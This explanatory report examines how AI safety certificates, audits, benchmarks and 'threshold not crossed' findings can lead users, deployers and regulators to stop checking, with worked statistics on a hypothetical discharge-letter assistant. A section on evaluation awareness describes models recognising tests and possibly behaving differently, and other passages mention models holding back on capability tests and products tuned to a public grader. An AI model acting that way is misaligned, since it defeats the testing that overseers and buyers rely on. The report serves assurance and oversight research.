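# Safety certificates and the scrutiny of deployed AI systems after they pass

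## What an AI safety certificate is and how a pass can end scrutiny

An AI safety certificate is an issuer's statement that a named AI system, or an organisation that builds or runs one, met named requirements on a given date. Insurers, governments and private inspectors have long certified ships, boilers, aircraft and electrical goods, mostly for people who had to rely on them and could not check them themselves. Buyers of AI are in much the same position. A hospital that wants software to draft letters about its patients cannot see how the underlying model produces its text, and few hospitals have the staff to test it thoroughly.

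In this report, a "pass" is any favourable result that others rely on, such as a certificate. It may also be a clean report or opinion from an audit, which is a structured examination of a system or organisation against criteria. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method used to compare AI models, a pass may be a score above the mark a buyer has set. A developer, the company that builds a system, may also test a new model and conclude that it falls short of some dangerous ability. Assurance is the activity of producing evidence about a system so that others can rely on it.

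After a system passes, the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, applies it to cases that no tester saw. Scrutiny means actively looking for faults after deployment, for example by checking outputs, running local tests, inspecting the deployer or investigating complaints. Certification raises the question of whether people scrutinise a system less because it passed, and whether they are right to.

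The argument for certifying AI starts from the premise that buyers cannot tell a good system from a bad one when sellers describe both in the same way. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", in which such buyers discount every seller's claims. A firm that pays for safety teams and testing therefore cannot charge more for its product. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and covers investors, not users, though hospitals and banks buying AI plausibly have the same difficulty.

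The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) gives a related reason, which is that assurance should raise confidence in AI and that confidence should lead to adoption. Certificates are therefore meant to be relied on. If every buyer still checked as much as before, a certificate would save nobody any work, so some drop in checking after a pass is not a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when people drop checks that the examiner did not do.

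### One certificate, part by part

In a hypothetical example, a software firm builds an AI assistant that drafts discharge letters for hospital patients, and a testing company certifies it.

| Part of the certificate | In the invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Object examined | Version 3.2 of the assistant, running on one fixed release of a language model |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 letter in 200 had a wrong drug or dose |
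| Method | Two pharmacists checked 2,000 letters drafted from old records |
| Date | 14 April 2026, valid for twelve months |
| Conditions | Adult wards, notes in English, a doctor reads and signs every letter |
| Issuer | A private testing company |
| Who paid | The software firm |
| Who relies on it | The hospital, its doctors and patients, its insurer, the health regulator |

A certificate's scope is the version, uses, risks, conditions and period that the pass covers. This certificate's scope is narrow in ways that are easy to miss. The pharmacists checked only for wrong drugs and doses, so an assistant that got all of these right but regularly left out the follow-up appointment would have passed. Nobody tested this assistant on children's wards. If the firm moves it to a newer language model in June, the hospital will be running a version that the pharmacists never examined, ten months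 before the certificate expires.

Unlike the other conditions, the requirement that a doctor read and sign every letter concerns what people do after the assistant passes. Hearing that the assistant has a certificate may lead doctors to sign letters without reading them, which would put the hospital outside the certificate's scope.

The last three rows matter because the software firm pays but is not the party most exposed to mistakes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this can go wrong without anybody lying. An evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report. The major risks lie outside that scope, and customers mistake a limited finding for a broad endorsement. If the evaluator also helped to design the safeguards, its objectivity is in doubt as well. Desai advises executives who buy AI to ask who did the assessment, with what expertise,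 which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The advice is still sound, and it amounts to asking for the information in every row of the table when the seller offers only the second.

### Four kinds of pass

The discharge-letter certificate rests on a product test, in which someone ran a particular system on particular inputs and measured the outputs. A pass shows how that version performed under those conditions, but not how the next version will perform or how the firm will respond when a hospital reports a fault.

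A management-system certificate is the issuer's statement that a company follows certain processes: it assesses risks before release, names the people responsible, keeps records and corrects what goes wrong. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, and can finish the job without measuring how often the company's model makes mistakes. A company with excellent procedures can therefore ship a poor product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish process from outcome in this way, and cite the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's complaint that a process-based approach records the steps a company took but not their results. However, good procedures also apply to the next version of the product, if the company really follows them, whereas a product test covers only the version tested.

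Passing a benchmark threshold may involve no issuer. A developer publishes a score, and a buyer or an official decides what mark is high enough. Benchmarks are cheaper to rerun than either of the certificates above and better for comparing models. But they usually test the model alone, without the hospital's software, staff and patients around it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates in controlled settings, from outcomes, the effects on people once the system is in use, and argue that outputs are a weak guide to outcomes. They add that capable models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" even to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure.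 A high score shows only how the model did on the benchmark's tasks, so the buyer still has to argue that those tasks resemble the job.

The fourth kind is a finding that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have published frameworks that name abilities they would treat as dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the extra safeguards they would then apply. They test for those abilities before release. A favourable finding means the developer judged that the tests did not show the named ability at the named level. It does not cover whether the model gives accurate medical advice or treats job applicants fairly, and a model just below the threshold could still be harmful. When the developer makes the finding itself, the same company issues the finding, pays for it and owns the model.

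Governments can also make such findings, and their criteria may not be public. On 9 September 2026, a group of AI policy advocates wrote to President Trump about a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asks the administration to publish the framework. There is an obvious reason for secrecy where the tests concern weapons, but outsiders who heard that a model had passed the review would not know what the reviewers had looked for, and so could not tell which checks still needed to be done.

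### The pass as a stopping rule

Every examiner has to decide when to stop testing. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald, working in a research group at Columbia University that served the American military, studied how many items an inspector needs to test before accepting or rejecting a batch. The usual method fixed the number beforehand. Under Wald's method, sequential testing, the inspector weighs the evidence so far after each item and then accepts the batch, rejects it or tests one more. The inspector makes this choice using two boundaries, calculated in advance from how often a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection would be tolerable. There is often enough evidence to decide early, so the method saves a great deal of testing.

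A stopping rule tells people when to stop gathering evidence. In Wald's version, the person who stops is the one who did the testing, and they stop because the evidence has answered their own question. Everyday stopping rules often lack this property. A hospital that checks no further because the assistant has a certificate is using the pass as a stopping rule, but the test answered someone else's question. The pharmacists had good reason to stop at 2,000 letters if they wanted an error rate for one version on adult wards. The hospital wants to know whether the assistant is safe on its own wards next winter, so it may need more evidence even if the pharmacists were right to stop.

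Three audiences may stop, and stopping is a different act for each of them.

Users stop scrutinizing a system when they accept its outputs without checking them. The doctor skims the letter or signs it unread. Each lapse affects one patient and leaves little trace, because the signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read the letter carefully.

For deployers, the decision to stop checking is more often about money and staff. The hospital skips a trial on its own records, keeps no log of corrections, does not test again after an update, or gives the reviewing pharmacist other work. These choices affect every letter the hospital sends. They also leave it no way to find out later that the certificate was wrong, because nobody can count the errors without a log.

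Regulators stop scrutinising a system when they treat the pass as proof that the firm complies. An inspectorate may put certified firms at the bottom of its visiting list or close a complaint once it sees the certificate. Some laws build in a degree of this. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that systems meeting certain recognised standards comply with the matching legal requirements. A regulator's mistake can affect a whole market. It can also combine with the other two mistakes, if the doctor assumes that the hospital tested the assistant, the hospital assumes that the testing company did, and the regulator relies on all three.

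### Two hypotheses about what follows

The substitution hypothesis is that a pass takes the place of later scrutiny. People have limited time, and a certificate lets them justify spending it elsewhere. They can also cite it in their defence if something goes wrong. If the hypothesis is right, users, deployers and regulators are likely to check a certified system less than a similar uncertified one, and faults outside the certificate's scope are likely to persist longer.

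The rival view, the complement hypothesis, is that a pass adds to scrutiny. To pass an audit, a company has to write down what its system is for, keep records of failures and put somebody in charge of them. The records, duties and trained staff remain after the audit, and outsiders can use them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification this way, as a means of turning internal practice into evidence that others can examine and compare. They compare it with cars, where buyers rely on standards and crash tests, and people also track incidents until the model leaves the road. In a second version of the hypothesis, scrutiny of the certified system does fall, but this is a gain because inspectors and hospital pharmacists can then turn to systems that nobody has examined or that could do more harm.

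Substitution and the complement hypothesis are harder to tell apart than they look. A drop in checking after a pass fits substitution, but it also fits the version of the complement hypothesis in which effort moves to riskier systems. Researchers can tell which explanation is right only by finding out where the effort went. A company that keeps better records after an audit will report more faults, so it may look less safe than a company that keeps none. Careful companies are probably keener to seek certificates, so the certificate may not be the cause of certified firms' good safety records. An audit could also affect people differently, for example by making a hospital's managers more watchful and its doctors less so.

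*Closing the AI Trust Gap* supports certification but warns that organisations may meet the regulatory minimum and go no further. As a remedy, it proposes basing certification on real-world outcomes. That would tie a pass more closely to what people care about, but they would still have to decide when to stop checking.

### The schemes in use in late 2026

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the main standard for management-system certificates in AI. To get one, an organisation has to set an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor its own performance and correct shortcomings. Separate certification companies, not the standards bodies, issue the certificates, usually on a three-year cycle with a surveillance audit each year. The scheme therefore includes some checking after the pass, but the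 auditors check the management system rather than the AI systems themselves.

AIUC-1, from the company AIUC, is a newer standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records with little supervision. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' body, the AICPA, now offer it together with a SOC 2 examination, an established review of how a firm protects the data it handles. The package includes technical testing of the agents, repeated every quarter. Repeating the tests directly addresses the problem of a pass going stale by limiting the tester's absence to three months, but it does not determine what the customer does between rounds.

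BSI, the British standards and certification body, added three schemes in October 2026. They cover high-risk biometrics (recognising people by their faces or other bodily traits), the performance of large language models, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Judging by their subjects, the first two seem closer to product tests and the third closer to a check on process, so a buyer told only that a product has "BSI assurance" would not know which kind of pass it had.

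Britain's September 2025 roadmap, which dates from the previous government, is a plan for developing an AI assurance market and does not certify any systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the British market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and thought that value could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. The department was promoting the industry, so its forecast deserves some caution. It also noted that independent third-party firms, which examine other organisations' systems, were a fairly small part of the market.

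The most prominent new source of passes is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The two-page text, much of which is quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), commits each company to four layers of control. First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, during training and after deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring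 and detection "are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The wording of the external layer limits what a pass under the accord could mean. An assessor who reports that controls operate as intended has compared them with the company's intentions, so a company that intended little could get a truthful and favourable report. Such a report would most resemble a management-system certificate, but readers could easily mistake it for a verdict on the models. Desai also points out that the signatories did not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that the accord names no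 auditors and has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Some features of the accord favour the complement hypothesis. Monitoring continues during deployment, an internal team has a standing duty to see that problems are fixed, and a board committee hears from people other than the managers who run the controls. If the companies carry this out, outside assessment will leave records and duties that make later scrutiny easier.

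Target dates followed in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors may so start work a month before the standards are in place, and the companies have set no deadline for them to finish.

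## How much a passed test proves and when it is reasonable to stop checking

The more a test proves, the more later checking a pass can replace. When a test counts failures, arithmetic can partly show how much it proved. Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 letters from the invented discharge-letter assistant and find no wrong drug or dose, and the hospitals using it send a total of 200,000 of its letters a month.

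### What a clean test rules out

A clean test does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the assistant gets a fraction p of its letters wrong, and failures are independent, the chance that all n letters in a test are right is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For 1,000 letters, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for any large clean test is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

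At 200,000 letters a month, an error rate of 0.3% means about 600 wrong letters. The assistant may be far better than that, but a test of 1,000 letters is too small to show it. An assistant that got 1 letter in 1,000 wrong, or 200 a month, would have a 37% chance of passing the test without an error.

Lowering the bound takes a great many letters. The last column below assumes that a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each one.

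| Letters checked, none wrong | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrong letters a month at that rate | Pharmacist hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 833 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 5,000 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 | 50,000 |

The last row amounts to three months of the assistant's output and roughly 30 years of one pharmacist's work.

The same reasoning applies to the certificate described earlier, which claimed that fewer than 1 letter in 200 had a wrong drug or dose. If the pharmacists found nine errors in the 2,000 letters, the claim would be true of the sample, but the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate would be about 1 in 127. They could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200 only if they found at most four errors.

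### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such testing would take for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

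Engineers could also try fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that critical software often needs to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate, whether or not it actually is. Engineers still use statistical testing, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends it for the most critical class of software while recognising how hard it is to show very high reliability that way. Engineers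 therefore also rely on other evidence and on argument, which can also fail. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators, insurers and users should do when expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong", and adds that human wickedness is not the issue.

Discharge letters do not need a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and a computer can draft test letters much faster than hospitals need them, which shortens testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day in use, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need 1.32 years of testing to meet the aircraft target. But they point out that somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For the assistant, the pharmacists' time limits how fast testing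 can go.

Real use can supply some of the missing evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping. The operator limits deployment at first, so that early failures can do little harm, and expands it as failure-free driving supports stronger predictions. A hospital could do the same by starting on one ward, with a doctor reading every letter and logging every correction. The passed test would then justify only a small start, and most of the proof would come from checks made during use.

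### How likely a passed system is to be defective

The rule of three gives the failure rates that would make a clean result surprising. It does not give the probability that this assistant is bad, which also depends on how common bad systems are. Suppose 10% of systems like this one are defective, meaning they have a fault the hospital would reject if it knew. The test catches 80% of defective systems and passes 95% of sound ones.

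Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are defective, and 20 of those pass a safety test, as do 855 of the 900 sound ones. A hospital choosing from the 875 that passed has a 2.3% chance (20 in 875) of getting a defective one. The chance was 10% before the test, so a pass gives the hospital good reason to worry less.

Now suppose that half of all defects lie outside the test's scope, such as missing follow-up appointments when the pharmacists checked only drugs and doses. The test still catches 40 of the 50 systems with defects inside its scope, but all 50 with defects outside it pass. Of the 915 systems that pass, 60 are defective, or 6.6%.

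Of those 60, 50 have the kind of defect that the test cannot find, so a second round that performed just as well on whatever the first round missed would lower the figure only to 6.0%. A different test that caught 80% of the defects outside the original scope would lower it to 2.4%.

The 10% in this example is invented, and real buyers rarely know the figure. If half of all systems were defective, a pass on the original test would leave a 17% chance of a bad one. A person who began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after 1,000 letters without an error, give only even odds that the next 1,000 will all be right. That starting view is too pessimistic for most commercial software, but any other needs justification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats this as a practical obstacle, since assessors seldom have grounds for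 a complete set of starting probabilities. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the partial beliefs they can defend. They then calculate the result using the starting view that is least favourable to the system among those that fit these beliefs.

### When a further check is worth its cost

It is rational to keep checking as long as the expected loss that another check would avoid exceeds what the check costs. The hospital can estimate that expected loss by multiplying three numbers: the probability that the system is defective, the chance that the check would find the defect, and the loss that finding it would avoid.

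Suppose a trial on the hospital's own records costs £20,000 and has a 50% chance of exposing a defect that would otherwise cost £1 million. If the probability of a defect is 6.6%, the trial avoids an expected loss of about £33,000, so the hospital should run it. If the trial finds nothing, the probability falls to 3.4%. A second £20,000 trial, equally good at finding what the first missed, would avoid an expected loss of only about £17,000, so the hospital should stop, even though about 1 in 30 systems that get this far are still defective.

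A hospital that overlooked the limits of the test would start from 2.3% instead of 6.6%. It would value the first trial at about £11,500 and skip it. The hospital would be using the same rule in both cases, and its only mistake would be overestimating what the test had covered.

The hospital also has good reason to stop testing if the results wouldn't change its decision to use the assistant. Further testing leaves doctors writing letters by hand for longer, and they make mistakes too. It may also keep the pharmacists from examining riskier systems.

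When to stop checking depends on the size of the possible loss, which depends largely on volume. A clinic that sends a tenth as many letters might face a loss of £100,000, and the same trial would then be worth only £3,300 to it. If the software firm sells to 40 hospitals like the first, one trial that protected them all would be worth about £1.3 million, so the firm should keep checking long after any single customer has reason to stop.

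That assumes the firm counts its customers' losses as its own. If patients and insurers bore 70% of the hospital's £1 million loss, the first trial would be worth only about £10,000 to the hospital. The hospital would then skip the trial, even though it would save more than it cost overall. Stopping can therefore be rational for an organisation even when too little checking has been done.

Doctors face the same choice with every letter. If reading one takes £2 worth of a doctor's time and catches 90% of errors, then at a failure rate of 0.3%, reading is worthwhile if the average error costs more than about £740. A wrong dose could easily cost more than that. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the average error would have to cost over £220,000. A test of 1,000 letters is far too small to show a rate that low, so passing it is not by itself a good reason for doctors to stop reading.

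### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

All of these calculations assume that the test letters resemble the ones hospitals will send, that failures are independent, and that the assistant stays the same, but all three assumptions tend to be false for AI products.

Butler and Finelli explain why the choice of test cases matters. Software does not wear out, and in their model each input produces either a right or a wrong answer, so the randomness comes from the stream of inputs. The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its inputs, and it can change when the assistant moves to another hospital even if the code stays the same. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 test letters concerned patients with kidney disease, who often need adjusted doses. Only those 10 letters are relevant to a kidney unit, so the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate there is 26%. Attackers make the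 problem harder because they search for inputs that make a system fail and then use them repeatedly.

Independence fails when one cause produces many errors. The 1,000 letters might come from 50 templates of 20 letters each, and a template that the assistant handles badly might spoil all 20. At the extreme, if letters from one template are either all right or all wrong, the pharmacists have in effect examined only 50 cases. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to 5.8%, which would allow more than 11,000 wrong letters in a month of 200,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles such clustering by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed. Clustering is likely with AI because many products use the same few language models, and a quirk in one model can show up at once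 in every hospital that uses it.

The assumption that the system stays the same is the easiest to check and probably the one that AI firms break most often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Strictly, a new version starts with no test letters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes methods for carrying evidence over from an older version, but some of them assume that the change was an improvement. That is hard to assume for language models, because an update can make most answers better and a few worse.

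### What a benchmark score is worth

Benchmark scores depend on the same assumptions, and buyers usually know less about how the testing went. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular benchmarks for language models and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, along with 196 precautions. In their scoring system, BenchRisk, each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and is initially treated as certain to happen. A benchmark earns points for precautions that make the failure less likely or less serious. Scores range from 0, if the benchmark has reduced none of the known risk, to 100, if it has removed all of it.

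One of the 57 is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. By the rule of three, an assistant with a failure rate of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of a clean run on 1,000 letters, but it has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten tries with fresh letters. A buyer who sees only the best run cannot tell whether it was the only try or one of ten. Brundage and colleagues make the related complaint that public information about AI evaluations is rarely enough to tell whether somebody softened or withheld the bad results.

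A safety score can also be misleading when the benchmark uses an automatic grader to mark answers, as many do. If the grader is public, a developer can build it into the product and block every answer it would mark as unsafe. The product then gets a perfect score, but any unsafe answers the grader misses still reach users.

The benchmarks scored worst on longevity, which is how well a score stays informative as developers learn the test. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less out of 100. They were also weak on comprehensiveness, where the best score was 59, and 16 had no remedy for defining their task too broadly for their questions to cover. They scored much better on consistency, which depends largely on asking enough questions to get a stable result. These benchmarks therefore tend to measure a failure rate quite precisely, but on cases that may not match the buyer's.

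BenchRisk also has weaknesses. Its severities and likelihoods are expert guesses, and five of the researchers agreed only moderately when they separately scored one benchmark. One of the researchers also worked on AILuminate, the safety benchmark that came top. As McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, academics built most of the other benchmarks to compare research methods, and they publish their questions so that colleagues can repeat the work. This is good scientific practice, but it shortens the time a benchmark stays useful. The low scores are therefore a reason not to treat these benchmarks as certificates, but they do not show that the benchmarks are unsuited to their intended purpose.

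### When the model recognises the test

Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise the problem of models that recognise a test and behave differently during it, which Butler and Finelli did not have to consider. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, no number of test cases will reveal how it behaves with customers.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports from the card that researchers examined activity inside the model and found signs that it recognised an evaluation in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. These included transcripts in which the model had not written that it was being tested, so a tester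 who read only its written reasoning would have missed many of these cases.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the same card, reports that remarks the model did write down rose by about 30% compared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the newer model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently, and saw no large change in how it reasoned about tests. The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, and it measures something different from the first figure.

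A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. One way to check whether recognition affects behaviour is to suppress the internal signs of recognition and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic included experiments of this kind in the card.

For the discharge-letter assistant, the damage might be small. If it recognised 29% of the test letters and took special care over them, the pharmacists would in effect have tested 710 letters instead of 1,000, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to 0.42%. But recognition is unlikely to be spread evenly across a test. *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the clear cases of recognition in the written reasoning came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, and testers rely on such scenarios to find out whether a model would deceive people or help with an attack. If a model recognised all of them, the test would show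 almost nothing about the behaviour that testers worry about most, however high the overall score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed among the limitations of its safety case that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

### "Threshold not crossed" as a pass

A model passes a test for dangerous abilities by failing at the tasks it is given. A weak prompt, too little computing time or a model that holds back can each cause that failure, so a careless test makes a pass more likely. A careless test of the discharge-letter assistant can also miss errors, but giving the assistant too little time would usually make it look worse.

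Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic treats its recent Mythos models as having reached CB-1. Its confidence that they fall short of CB-2 has varied. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It revised the CB-2 threshold in August, and in September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the revised threshold.

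Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence. Participants used the model in two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 in the first and 14 of 16 in the second thought the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that matching the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new its ideas were.

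Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, agrees with the finding but asks what higher number would have led to a different finding. A pass doesn't mean much unless the failing score was fixed in advance, because otherwise each model can do somewhat better than the last and still pass. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

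The number of participants is also small. Even if all 16 participants in a scenario had worked alone and none had produced a feasible plan, the exact formula behind the rule of three would allow a success rate of up to 17%. They worked in teams, so there were fewer than 16 attempts. The comparison is rough because experts can see why a plan failed and how far off it was, but someone trying to build a weapon may need to succeed only once.

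*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agreed with the same finding for the previous model, but raised several objections to the testing. Only three experts gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic had also disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to review for other dangers.

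Anthropic kept its precautions after the finding. Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions already fall in this grey area below a threshold, and proposes warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Outsiders would learn more from these levels than from a statement that a threshold was not crossed.

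The rule about further checks gives a fairly clear answer here, even with very rough numbers. Suppose the judgement on Mythos 5.2 has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error would cause an expected loss of £10 billion after allowing for the safeguards, and an outside review would have a 1 in 10 chance of finding the error. The review would then be worth up to £10 million, probably far more than it would cost to have a few specialists read the unpublished data and question Anthropic's staff, as the Mythos 5.1 review recommends. Most of the loss would fall on people outside the company, so Anthropic's own costs and benefits are a poor guide to when to stop checking.

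## How a narrow finding comes to be read as general safety

To judge how much a pass proves, a buyer needs to know what the examiners checked, how many cases they tried and how many failed. Most people who rely on a pass never see these details, only a summary, a badge or a ticked box that leaves out part of what the examiners found.

### From the test report to the patient

Suppose that in the invented example the two pharmacists found nine letters with a wrong drug or dose among the 2,000 they checked. Their finding might reach patients like this:

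| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out | Who gains from the omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test report | "Version 3.2: 9 of 2,000 letters had a wrong drug or dose. We did not check for omissions." | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Summary | "Fewer than 1 letter in 200 had a medication error" | The version, the sample size and the unchecked faults | The software firm, and readers in a hurry |
| Badge on the firm's website | "Independently certified safe AI" | The error rate, the date, the conditions and the limit to drugs and doses | The firm, which can show the badge beside any version and to any ward |
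| Procurement form | "Safety certification? Yes" | The issuer and the kind of pass | Purchasing staff, who can compare bids quickly, and rivals with weaker certificates |
| Patient leaflet | "We use safety-certified AI to help write your letter" | The fact that the hospital did no testing of its own | The hospital |

A narrow finding can come to be read as general safety without anyone lying, though "certified safe" is a stretch. Summaries are useful because few people would read a long report in full, but the people who write them mostly have a reason to keep the good news and cut the limits. The most dangerous omission here is probably the condition that a doctor reads and signs every letter, which is lost once the finding is reduced to a badge. Some of the narrowing can happen earlier. Desai describes a developer who disputes an evaluator's finding of a serious weakness or pushes to narrow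 its scope.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) traces a similar process, document by document, for prescription drugs in the United States. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spend up to a year on a company's trial data. Their public reviews always include figures for benefit and harm but typically run to hundreds of pages. The company then writes the label for doctors, and the FDA approves it. On the label for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors may add to an antidepressant, the company wrote that the drug beat a placebo on a depression scale, but not by how much. Journal articles about the two trials described the drug as "well tolerated", although 25% of patients taking it developed a severe inability to keep still, against 4% on placebo. A magazine advertisement gave no figures for benefit.

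Such advertisements were normal. In an earlier survey of popular magazines, Schwartz and Woloshin had found that only 13% of drug advertisements gave any data on benefit. This was legal because the FDA interpreted the rule that advertisements must cover "effectiveness" as requiring them only to name the condition the drug treats. FDA guidance also recommended less detail on labels in some cases, such as when a new drug works much like others of its type. So sellers were not the only ones leaving out information. Schwartz and Woloshin co-founded a company that provides drug data, so they had an interest in making this criticism, but anyone can check the omissions against the FDA's published reviews.

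### What people thought the padlock meant

For many years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a visitor and the site so that outsiders cannot read or alter it. The padlock applied only to the connection, so a fraudster's fake bank website could display it too.

In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon or no icon. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% for the tune icon and 50% for no icon. At the end, everyone saw the padlock and ticked what they thought it meant. Only 11% ticked connection security alone, while 59% ticked it along with other meanings and 30% ticked only other meanings,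 such as protection from phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into giving up passwords.

The 11% figure comes from a strict count, in which anyone who also ticked "the website is secure" was counted as mistaken, even if they meant only that the connection was secure. The 30% figure, and the 51% who thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data, are harder to explain this way. In a separate survey of 463 people that RTÉ describes, 63% thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% gave the right meaning.

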